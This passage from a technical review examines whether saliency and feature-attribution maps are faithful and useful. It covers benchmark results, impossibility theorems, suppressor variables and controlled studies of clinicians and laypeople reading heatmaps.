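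Plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients get nearly perfect scores on DiFull, as expected, because a gradient with respect to a disconnected input is zero by definition. Occlusion also does well because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. RISE does poorly because its random masks cover connected and disconnected areas together, so it credits both.

On the ordinary grid, where all four photographs are connected, the ranking looked different at first. Grad-CAM located the right cell well, while gradient-based maps of the pixels were almost as bright outside it as inside. But Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, which is much easier than explaining the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied every method at the same layer, integrated gradients and gradient × input did about as well as Grad-CAM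 at the last layer, and Grad-CAM did badly at the early ones. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from the layer where people usually apply it.

Blurring the pixel maps also closed the gap. On VGG11, integrated gradients smoothed with a kernel 257 pixels wide beat Grad-CAM, even though they explained the whole network. Each cell is only 224 pixels wide, so this smoothing adds up the scores across a neighbourhood and discards the detail within it. The test can't detect that loss because it measures only which cell is bright. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't measure whether a map marks the right part of the correct photograph.

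### Why radiologists' outlines are a different standard

For most real images, the only reference for checking a saliency map is a person's drawing of where the object or disease is. Agreement with the drawing supports the map's plausibility, but it supports the map's faithfulness only if the model uses the same evidence as the person.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) made this comparison on chest X-rays in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) checked whether the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline of a finding. Across 520 findings from Stanford Hospital, it fell inside for 57.5% with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point hit the outline 88.8% of the time.

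These figures don't show whether the map or the model was at fault. The map may have missed the evidence the network used, or the network may have used something other than the disease, in which case a faithful map should miss the outline. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes COVID-19 classifiers that had learned traces of how each hospital acquired its images instead of signs of disease. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) calls a map of such a decision "a faithful map of the wrong cause". The difference between the two networks is just as ambiguous, because changing the network changes both the evidence it uses and how well Grad-CAM works.

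High agreement can also be misleading. The convolutional network's maps hit the outline of an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time at one hospital, but the heart is large and near the middle of the image, so a map that always pointed there might also do well. Nishankar and colleagues found a similar problem with photographs. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored highest when the target was a box around the object, but using pixel-level outlines, the researchers found that these scores were largely due to an easy test rather than accurate maps.

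Human gaze can be a weak reference. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) tracked where radiologists looked and found that each radiologist's gaze was only slightly more similar to the average of the others' than to a general tendency to look at the centre.

Finding out whether the map or the model is at fault requires changing the image. If covering the outlined disease lowers the model's output but the map is dark there, the map has missed evidence the model uses. If covering the disease changes nothing but covering a hospital marker lowers the output, the model is at fault, and a map that highlights the marker is correct.

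### Are planted features too simple?

Planted features are usually compact and conspicuous, and networks learn them unusually strongly. Natural evidence often has none of these properties. A diagnosis may depend on faint texture across both lungs, or on several signs that can replace each other. Finding a planted emoji shows that a method can detect that kind of cue in that sort of network, but it is little evidence that the method will detect these natural patterns.

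Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If a method can't find a strong cue that is the only evidence for an answer, we have little reason to trust it with a weak one. But this holds only if the reference region is correct, and it wasn't for the star and the wallet. A method may also miss one kind of cue, such as blur, and still find another, such as tags.

More realistic features would make a map's success more convincing, but they also make the correct answer less certain. When Casper and colleagues used natural objects such as forks and apples as triggers instead of patches, the triggers worked only 31% to 43% of the time. In most of those images, the network didn't follow the planted rule, so missing the fork couldn't be counted as an error in the map. Zhou and colleagues hope that image generators will let researchers plant realistic features while keeping control over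 the labels.

They also recommend testing a method before anyone relies on it in practice. Developers can plant the kind of cue they fear, such as a hospital tag, in a copy of their own training data, train a network that must use it, and check whether the method marks it. The results of Adebayo and Clark suggest also training a second network for which the tag predicts nothing. If the method marks the tag equally brightly for both networks, developers can't use it to determine whether their real model relies on such a tag.

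## What a correctly computed map still cannot tell

Take two models with a single feature, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$. Both return 0 at the baseline, $x = 0$, and 1 at the input, $x = 1$. Completeness makes the scores add up to this rise, and there is only one feature, so every complete method gives it a score of 1 in both models. That score is correct. But the two models behave very differently around the input:

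| | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 1 minus output at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Output at 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |
| Output at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second model's output peaks at $x = 0.75$ and is decreasing at the input. If the output were a credit score, an applicant who raised the feature slightly would gain under $f$ and lose under $g$. Halving the feature would halve the score under $f$ and leave it unchanged under $g$.

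A contribution score therefore doesn't measure sensitivity. A positive score doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. For example, the function $4x^2 - 4x$ is 0 at both the baseline $x = 0$ and the input $x = 1$, so a complete method gives its feature no credit, yet its slope at the input is 4. The score measures only the feature's contribution relative to the baseline. With a single feature, this equals the drop in output when the baseline value replaces the input, but the AND/OR table showed that the two can differ when there are several features.

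### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this example into a general result. They treat the reader of a map as someone running a hypothesis test. There are two possibilities for how the model behaves near the input, for instance that the output rises with a feature or that it falls, and the reader has to decide between them from the scores. Let $p_1$ be the probability of a correct answer when the output rises and $p_2$ the probability when it falls, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Then, however the reader decides,

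$$p_1 + p_2 \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin already achieves a sum of 1.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear, like integrated gradients and SHAP. If a model is a sum of functions that each read one feature, such a method scores each feature by how far its own function rises from the baseline to the input. (For SHAP, this assumes that the user fills in missing features independently.)
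- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that bend. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the reader is asking about.

The proof builds two models that the map can't tell apart:

1. Near the input, draw one function of the feature that rises and another that falls, with the same value at the input itself.
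2. Between this neighbourhood and the baseline, bend both functions so that they also meet at the baseline.
3. Both functions now rise by the same amount from the baseline to the input, so the feature gets the same score in both. Give the other features identical functions in the two models, and the complete maps are identical too.
4. A reader who answers "rises" with probability $p$ on seeing this map is right with probability $p$ for the first model and $1 - p$ for the second. The two probabilities add up to 1.

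The same argument works for any two local behaviours, not just rising and falling, and the bending in the second step can produce any score. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three common uses of maps: describing how a model behaves locally, spotting spurious features, and telling people what to change to get a different decision (algorithmic recourse).

The theorem depends on the model being able to bend, so it doesn't cover linear models. Dividing a linear model's score $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ by $x_i - b_i$ gives the slope $w_i$. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient either, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient can distinguish $f$ from $g$, but it describes the function at only one point, and the function may bend just beyond it.

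The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that a rich class of models contains pairs with the same map and opposite behaviour, but not that training often produces such pairs. Scores from an ordinary network may well carry some information about its local behaviour, but the reader can't tell from the map whether a particular network's scores do.

The theorem concerns what a reader can infer from a method that satisfies both completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients do. People sometimes cite it for a different claim. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

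### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. They report that once the question is concrete, this simple approach can outperform many more complex attribution methods.

One extra evaluation at 1.1 shows whether a small increase helps for $f$ and $g$. Questions about a whole neighbourhood can be tested by sampling points from it. Suppose an applicant wants to know whether any modest change to their application would reverse a refusal. If at least 1% of the possible changes would, the chance that 300 random tries miss all of them is at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Any successful tries also show the applicant what to change, which saliency scores do not.

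The number of tests needed depends on the question. If only one change in a million alters the model's output, random sampling will almost certainly miss it. With thousands of pixels, there are too many combinations to test unless one first narrows the question, for instance to whether covering a particular hospital marker changes the diagnosis. A map can still suggest which marker to cover.

### Later work on the theorem

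The main follow-up comes from Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Start with all functions in some class $\mathcal{F}$ that give the same output as the model at the input. Call this set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, and let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ be those that also have the same explanation there. The explanation is informative if

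$$\text{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < \text{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}),$$

where Rad is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random noise.

By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions, because a function with a given value and slope at one point can behave in almost any way elsewhere. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees. Gradients become informative if the function is also assumed to have small gradients and low curvature, and SHAP does if the trees are assumed to be shallow. An explanation can also become informative if the developer vouches that it holds throughout a region around the input.

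The one-feature example shows how an assumption of this kind helps. Suppose the developer guarantees that the second derivative never exceeds $K$ in size. With a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and a score of 1, Taylor's theorem gives

$$|f'(1) - 1| \le K/2.$$

If $K$ is below 2, the slope must be positive, so the score does reveal the direction. The second derivative of $g$ is −4, which allows any slope from −1 to 3, and the slope of $g$ is −1.

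Günther and colleagues conclude that without a guarantee of simplicity or local stability, current explanations of single outputs are meaningless. They find it hard to imagine that such explanations would be appropriate under the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. "Meaningless" seems too strong, because their measure concerns the whole function, while an applicant may care only about what happens near their own application. The gradient distinguishes $f$ from $g$ even though it is uninformative in their sense. Their results also concern tabular data, and they leave the implications for images to future work.

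*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods that satisfy the axioms tend to produce similar attributions. When a model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, the axioms allow only one map, so if integrated gradients and SHAP agree on such a model, the second map adds no evidence to the first.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) present another impossibility result in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They argue that no ranking of collinear features, which rise and fall together, can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and that ordering a collinear pair amounts to a coin flip. They checked their proofs by computer. As a solution, they propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. This may make the ranking more stable, but someone who received a decision from one model would then get an explanation of the ensemble.

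### Suppressor variables

In the theorem, the map misleads about the model. It can also describe the model accurately and mislead about the world. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a small case. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. One sensor measures the label plus some noise, $x_1 = y + \eta$, and a second sensor measures only the noise, $x_2 = \eta$. The model

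$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = y$$

is always right. It needs the second sensor to cancel the noise in the first, although the second sensor on its own predicts the label no better than guessing. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

Here are two inputs with the same label, scored against a baseline of zero:

| Label | Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
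| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | (4, −3) |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | (−2, 3) |

In the second row, the sensor that carries no information about the label gets all the positive credit, and the informative sensor appears as evidence against the label. The scores still describe the arithmetic accurately. Setting $x_2$ to zero in that row drops the output from 1 to −2, which gives the wrong label, so a removal test would confirm that $x_2$ matters. Wilming and colleagues derive this for pixel flipping, the deletion test for images, and for permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss in performance.

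The misleading score can be larger than the informative one. In the general version of the example, both sensors have noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,\frac{c\, s_1}{s_2}.$$

With $c = 0.9$, $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0.1$, the ratio is −9, so a gradient map would be nine times as bright for the sensor that carries no information about the label.

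*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes how a map could mislead a doctor. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading, and the map marks age as important. A doctor might then wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor. In hiring, a high score for a protected attribute could mean that the model exploits the attribute, or that it uses the attribute to remove its influence from other features. An auditor would want to treat these cases differently but could not tell them apart from the map.

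A proposed requirement would prevent the mistake by allowing a feature to be marked as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation all violate this requirement. The weights of a simple linear model violate it too, so replacing the black box with a transparent model doesn't help.

Even whether the model depends on $x_2$ has two answers. The output changes if the second sensor breaks and reports zero, but it stays the same if the noise changes, because both sensors' readings then change together. A map computed by altering one feature at a time describes the effect of a change like the broken sensor. Haufe and colleagues have the change in noise in mind when they question whether such a model "uses" the feature.

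One method that meets their requirement is Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the output equals the label, so the covariances are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ (if both labels are equally common). This is the right answer for a scientist looking for features related to the label, but a dangerous one for an engineer deciding which sensors to remove, because the model fails without the second sensor. Pattern in this form also gives one map for the whole model instead of one for each input, though newer variants extend it to non-linear models and single outputs.

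Nobody knows how often suppressors distort maps in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many methods failed to reject suppressors in simulations, but says the effect is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. It recommends running simulations with realistic data from each field.

The cat and dog watermarks offer an indirect test of suppression. A network trained with watermarks on half of each class might learn to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath, which would make the watermark a suppressor. Clark and colleagues reasoned that this network's maps should then mark the watermark much more strongly than those of a network that had never seen one. The difference was small, so suppression doesn't explain much of the watermark's brightness in the maps.

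### Where, but not what

A heatmap of a photograph has one number per pixel, so it can show where the evidence is but not what it consists of. If the goldfinch's wing is bright in the heatmap, the network may have responded to its yellow colour, the shape of its edge or the texture of its feathers.

Merging the colour channels discards some of this information. Suppose one classifier detects red by scoring a pixel as red minus green, and another detects green by scoring it as green minus red. Their gradients with respect to red, green and blue are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). If we keep only the largest absolute value across the channels, as Simonyan and colleagues did, the pixel gets the value 1 in both maps, so the maps are identical.

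Akhtar and Jalwana imagine two photographs with similar silhouettes, one of a panda on a chair and the other of a queen on a throne. A saliency method could give both nearly the same map, although the network must be responding to very different things. They take this as a sign that such maps depend only weakly on the classifier. A simpler explanation is that both maps may be correct, since the evidence can be in the same place in both photographs and differ in every other way.

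Keeping the colour channels separate recovers a little information. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues described each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation and measured how much of the importance went to lightness. But the result supported their conclusion from the watermarks, and no choice of colour channels gives shape or texture its own score.

Changing one property while keeping the rest fixed is more reliable. For example, one can recolour the wing without altering its outline, or smooth out the feathers without altering the colour, and see which change lowers the logit. The map shows where to make the changes.

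### Interactions hidden in single scores

The AND/OR table showed that one score per feature can hide whether a model needs both features or only one. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) works through a case where an interaction disappears into scores that look like separate contributions. The model is

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_1 x_2^2,$$

with a baseline of zero. The first term belongs to $x_1$ alone. The second, $I = x_1 x_2^2$, vanishes if either feature is zero. Each method divides $I$ differently:

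| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $x_1 + I$ | $2I$ | (2, 2) |
| Integrated gradients | $x_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}I$ | $\tfrac{2}{3}I$ | (1.33, 0.67) |
| Shapley values | $x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}I$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}I$ | (1.5, 0.5) |

Integrated gradients give $x_2$ the larger part of the interaction because the square makes the output rise faster in $x_2$ along the path. Shapley values divide the interaction equally, since neither feature can produce it without the other. Gradient × input counts it three times, so the scores add up to 4 when the output is 2.

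A reader who sees the attributions (1.33, 0.67) can't tell that the inputs interact. The linear model $\tfrac{4}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2$ has the same integrated gradients at (1, 1) and the same output, 2. But if $x_1$ is set to 0, the linear model still returns 0.67, while the original returns 0.

One remedy is to add scores for pairs of features, but a 224 × 224 photograph has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and pair scores don't cover interactions among three or more features. Another remedy is to score groups of features. In response to the impossibility theorem, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores fail even for extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It describes this as more surprising than failure on the complicated functions in the theorem. It also proves a positive result for group scores, but someone still has to find the right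 groups. For the model above, the group score for both features would be 2, which is correct but doesn't show that $x_1$ could produce half of it alone.

### What the negative results leave standing

Defenders of attribution can accept all of this. Sarpong and Commey, who hold that a map has meaning only relative to its assumptions, also distinguish attribution from causal effects and call confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. On this view, the score of 1 for both $f$ and $g$ and the scores of 4 and −3 for the two sensors measure what they were defined to measure, and the mistake is to read them as slopes or as facts about the label.

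*Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* argues for completeness because it gives each score a tangible meaning. The score measures a feature's contribution relative to the change in output from the baseline, so readers can understand it without comparing several inputs.

The reply is correct, since none of the results shows that integrated gradients or Shapley values miscalculate the quantity they define. But few people want that quantity for its own sake, particularly when the baseline is a black image. It is more useful when the baseline is a case the reader cares about, as in the credit notices.

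Haufe and colleagues compare what three people might need to know about the same model. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know everything the model relies on, including suppressors. A regulator needs to know whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions, and a physician needs to know whether the model relies on features without biological relevance. An accurate account of the model may be enough for the developer. The regulator and the physician also need to know how the features relate to each other and to the real-world outcome, which neither the model's output nor any map of it contains.

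## Testing whether maps help people

Developers, regulators and physicians want saliency maps to help them do some job better. Researchers can test directly whether the maps help by giving people a task, showing maps to only some of them and comparing the results.

### Tasks and controls

Most studies use one of four tasks:

- **Predicting the model.** Participants study some inputs with the model's outputs and maps, and then say what the model will output for new inputs.
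- **Judging its answers.** Participants see an answer with its map and say whether the answer is right.
- **Finding a bias.** Participants have to discover, for example, that a classifier goes by the snow and not by the wolf.
- **Making a decision.** Participants make a diagnosis or other decision themselves, with the model's advice.

Asking people which map they prefer measures how plausible the maps look. In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026), five experienced clinicians compared pairs of heatmaps for 20 cases and said which looked more clinically reasonable and trustworthy. A clinician could consistently prefer one method's heatmaps without diagnosing any better when using them.

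The result of any of the four tasks depends on what researchers compare it with. If one group sees the model's answer with a map and the other sees nothing, researchers will credit the map with the benefit of the answer. Both groups therefore need to see the answer, and preferably the model's confidence, which is easy to display. A third group should see a map unrelated to the model, because any picture with bright regions may make people look more carefully. For decisions, researchers also need to measure the model's accuracy alone, since people who overrule it may do worse than if they had accepted its answers.

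### Predicting what the model will do

The best-known controlled studies of heatmaps for photographs date from 2020 and 2021. They used convolutional networks that are now old, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest, but their designs are still instructive.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, everyone saw 12 similar examples and whether the network had got them right. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map for each example, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Those who saw the maps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for the others, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045).

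Even the higher figure is poor, because answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly. Participants tended to assume that the network would be right. With or without maps, they correctly predicted only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses.

The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. Participants were asked what the network responded to. Features a map can mark, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9% of those mentioned by participants with maps, compared with 54.6% for participants without them. Participants with maps said less about colour and background. This could be a disadvantage if a network's mistakes depend on something like contrast, which has no location. Alqaraawi and colleagues also noticed that the maps were of little use when the network missed an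 animal, because they highlighted hardly any evidence and couldn't show what was lacking.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants saw five photographs with a network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Most groups also saw maps of the five training photographs. Nobody saw maps of the new ones, because a map that gave away the answer would have let participants score perfectly without learning anything about the network.

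If $\psi_{\text{map}}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who trained with maps and $\psi_0(x)$ that of a person who trained without them, the usefulness of a method is

$$\frac{\Pr\big(\psi_{\text{map}}(x) = f(x)\big)}{\Pr\big(\psi_0(x) = f(x)\big)},$$

combined over the three rounds. A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference. The control group saw maps from an algorithm that marks eye-catching regions without consulting the network. Values in bold are significantly better than no map:

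| Maps shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching regions (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The first task tested whether people could find a bias. The network relied on the background and was wrong on half of the photographs, so knowing the animals didn't help people predict its output. In the last round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted its output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. The control maps didn't help, which is good evidence that the improvement came from information about this network and not just from the presence of a heatmap.

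In the second task, the network distinguished two plant families whose leaves laypeople can't tell apart by shape. The third task used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused, and no method helped. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. They support this with their finding that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. Their explanation is plausible, but with only three tasks it is hard to rule out that some other difference between the fox task and the other two was the cause.

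They also compared usefulness with the deletion score and found no positive relation. If anything, methods with better deletion scores were slightly less useful. Either faithfulness matters less to people than one would think, or the deletion score measures it poorly, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 laypeople photographs with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. One group saw only this information. Other groups also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from Extremal Perturbation (a learned mask), three similar training photographs of the predicted class, or a heatmap from a salient-object detector, which outlines the most conspicuous object without using the classifier.

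On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the label and the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw the best heatmap were right 88.8% of the time. All three heatmap groups beat the program by 6 to 8 percentage points, including the group that saw maps from the salient-object detector, which doesn't use the classifier. The detector's maps were therefore within about two points of the best heatmap, so probably half or more of the heatmaps' benefit did not come from explaining the network.

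With photographs of dog breeds, which most laypeople don't know, the program was right 81.1% of the time, and every group that saw heatmaps did worse. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a harder mix that included adversarial images, which have tiny changes that make the network fail. For dogs, people who saw only the network's confidence judged 61.7% of this mix correctly. People who saw Extremal Perturbation maps judged 56.7% correctly, which was significantly lower.

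On the harder ImageNet mix, people who saw the three similar photographs were more accurate than people who saw any of the heatmaps. The pattern was the same among eleven machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar photographs were 76.7% accurate and the five who saw Grad-CAM were 68.0% accurate, but these groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

Nguyen and colleagues are often cited for finding that automatic scores hardly predict whether a map helps people. The highest correlation between a score and people's accuracy was 0.22. All three scores measure how well a map matches a box drawn around the object, so the finding is evidence against scoring maps by plausibility but doesn't concern faithfulness.

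*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one, people saw a network's classification of a bird with a Grad-CAM map and said whether they believed it. They believed 72.4% of the right answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones. In another, they saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible species, without the names, and had to pick the right species. They picked correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is about chance. In those cases, they could still identify the species the network had chosen 53.6% of the time. The maps therefore gave people some idea of which species the network had chosen, but didn't help them tell whether it was right.

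In a study by Kim and colleagues, people who saw explanations believed two thirds of the wrong answers. The researchers conclude that explanations lead people to trust wrong answers. They may well be right, but no group saw the classifications without explanations, so people might have believed just as many anyway.

The BagNet results show that people can struggle to read even an accurate map. BagNet scores a class by adding up the values in that class's heatmap, so the map accurately shows where the score comes from. To find the predicted bird, participants only had to pick the map with the most evidence. They succeeded 50.4% of the time when the network's prediction was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong.

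### Clinicians with and without heatmaps

The strongest recent result in favour of heatmaps comes from mammography. Pesapane and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The radiologists read first alone, then with an AI's recommendation, and finally with both the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category.

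When the false advice came first, the radiologists followed it in 36.1% of cases without the heatmap and 17.8% with it. When they gave their own opinion first, they wrongly changed it to match the advice in 33.9% of cases without the heatmap and 17.2% with it. The least experienced radiologists improved most.

The effect is large, but the radiologists always saw the heatmaps last, after two rounds of practice, and none of them saw irrelevant heatmaps for comparison. The errors were also artificial. If the heatmaps came from the unaltered network, they corresponded to its original recommendation, and a mismatch with the advice on the screen could have alerted the radiologists. A network's real mistakes may not produce such a mismatch.

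Reading order is a problem in other studies too. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM and read about 25% faster. But they had always read the same scans without it first, so a second look could explain both gains. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* has the same weakness, since six intensive-care doctors saw the heatmap immediately after their unaided reading. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* uses a better comparison for diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces, because both groups see the classifier's prediction and only one also sees saliency maps.

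A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, counted 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions. Of these, 23 found an improvement and four found no significant change. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments. The improvements in decisions are hard to interpret because some include the benefit of the AI itself, such as a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad maps.

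Some older studies were less encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians received predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Their accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, which is not a significant difference. Gaube and colleagues tested marked-up chest X-rays. According to Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, the markings made doctors who weren't radiologists more accurate. Radiologists became more confident but not significantly more accurate.

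Prinster and colleagues (2024) also studied chest X-rays. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), they found that explanations that marked features of the image improved accuracy more than explanations based on typical examples. But one of the researchers told the Radiological Society of North America that doctors also trusted the AI more quickly when they saw explanations that marked features, whether or not the AI was right.

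The effect of an explanation may depend on the reader's expertise. Xu, Gru, Elhadad and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of explanation for skin diagnoses with 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. With explanations written by a language model, laypeople did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, while experienced physicians benefited either way. That result is for text and may not hold for heatmaps. In the mammography study, beginners gained the most.

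HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports a suggestion that users commit to a first diagnosis before they see the AI's. Four eye doctors in training did this unprompted in *Co-Annotator* (2026), reading the scan first and then turning on the guidance to check their work. But this is unlikely to be enough, because the mammography readers who had already formed an opinion followed false advice almost as often as those who saw the advice first.

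### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's wrong answer, and it can happen without a heatmap. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a 2026 study of 60 mammograms in which the AI missed the cancer in 14 cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that such misses lowered the radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, by 32 percentage points.

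Measuring over-reliance requires knowing which of the AI's answers are wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants appeared to over-rely on an AI in 15.6% of trials. The figure fell to 7.8% when the researchers used an independent standard set by radiologists and kept only the 27 unambiguous images out of 50. Dropping the other 23 images accounts for part of the fall, but correcting five labels also removed 101 trials from the over-reliance count and added 51. In all the remaining cases of over-reliance, participants had accepted that nothing was there when something was. A heatmap is least likely to help with this kind of error, because it has little to mark.

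Clinicians' opinions are a poor substitute for such measurements. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* gave saliency maps the lowest average score of all the explanations they tried, and one complained that the map doesn't show whether the AI is confident. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists found the maps too broad, and five of them said they fully distrusted the model. But *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* suggests that clinicians may say they are sceptical of an AI's advice and rely on it anyway.

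### Is usefulness the real standard?

Colin and colleagues think maps should be judged by whether they help people. They cite psychologists who hold that explanations exist to help us learn rules that apply to new cases, and their prediction task measures whether maps do this. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that explanations of an AI may be worth having even if they don't replicate its reasoning. It compares them to doctors' explanations of their own decisions, which other experts rely on even though they can also be biased and overconfident. The paper cites Senoner and colleagues, who found that saliency masks made experts more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

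Critics reply that a map can be persuasive without being faithful, and can raise trust without raising accuracy. In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake reviews, which Alqaraawi and colleagues recount, highlighted words made people trust a classifier more even when the words were chosen at random. Many people also value explanations that have done little to help them. After the bird and object tasks, Kim and colleagues' participants said they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

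The critics could make a stronger point, which is that mere persuasion can raise accuracy too. Take a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the AI is right in a share $q$ of cases, and a reader follows a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. The reader's accuracy is then

$$q\,a + (1 - q)(1 - b).$$

The numbers in this table are invented. The persuasive map makes the reader follow all advice more often, while the informative one helps only with spotting errors:

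| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 80% | 40% | 78% | 70% |
| Persuasive map | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |
| Informative map | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

When the AI is good, readers are more accurate with the persuasive map, although it makes them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Following the AI blindly would be more accurate still, at 90%. A study that reports only a gain in accuracy therefore can't show that the map gave readers any information. It has to report $a$ and $b$ separately. Pesapane and colleagues measured how often readers followed wrong advice, so their result is more interesting than the rise from 96.7% to 99.9% on the lung scans.

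### Evidence that would separate help from persuasion

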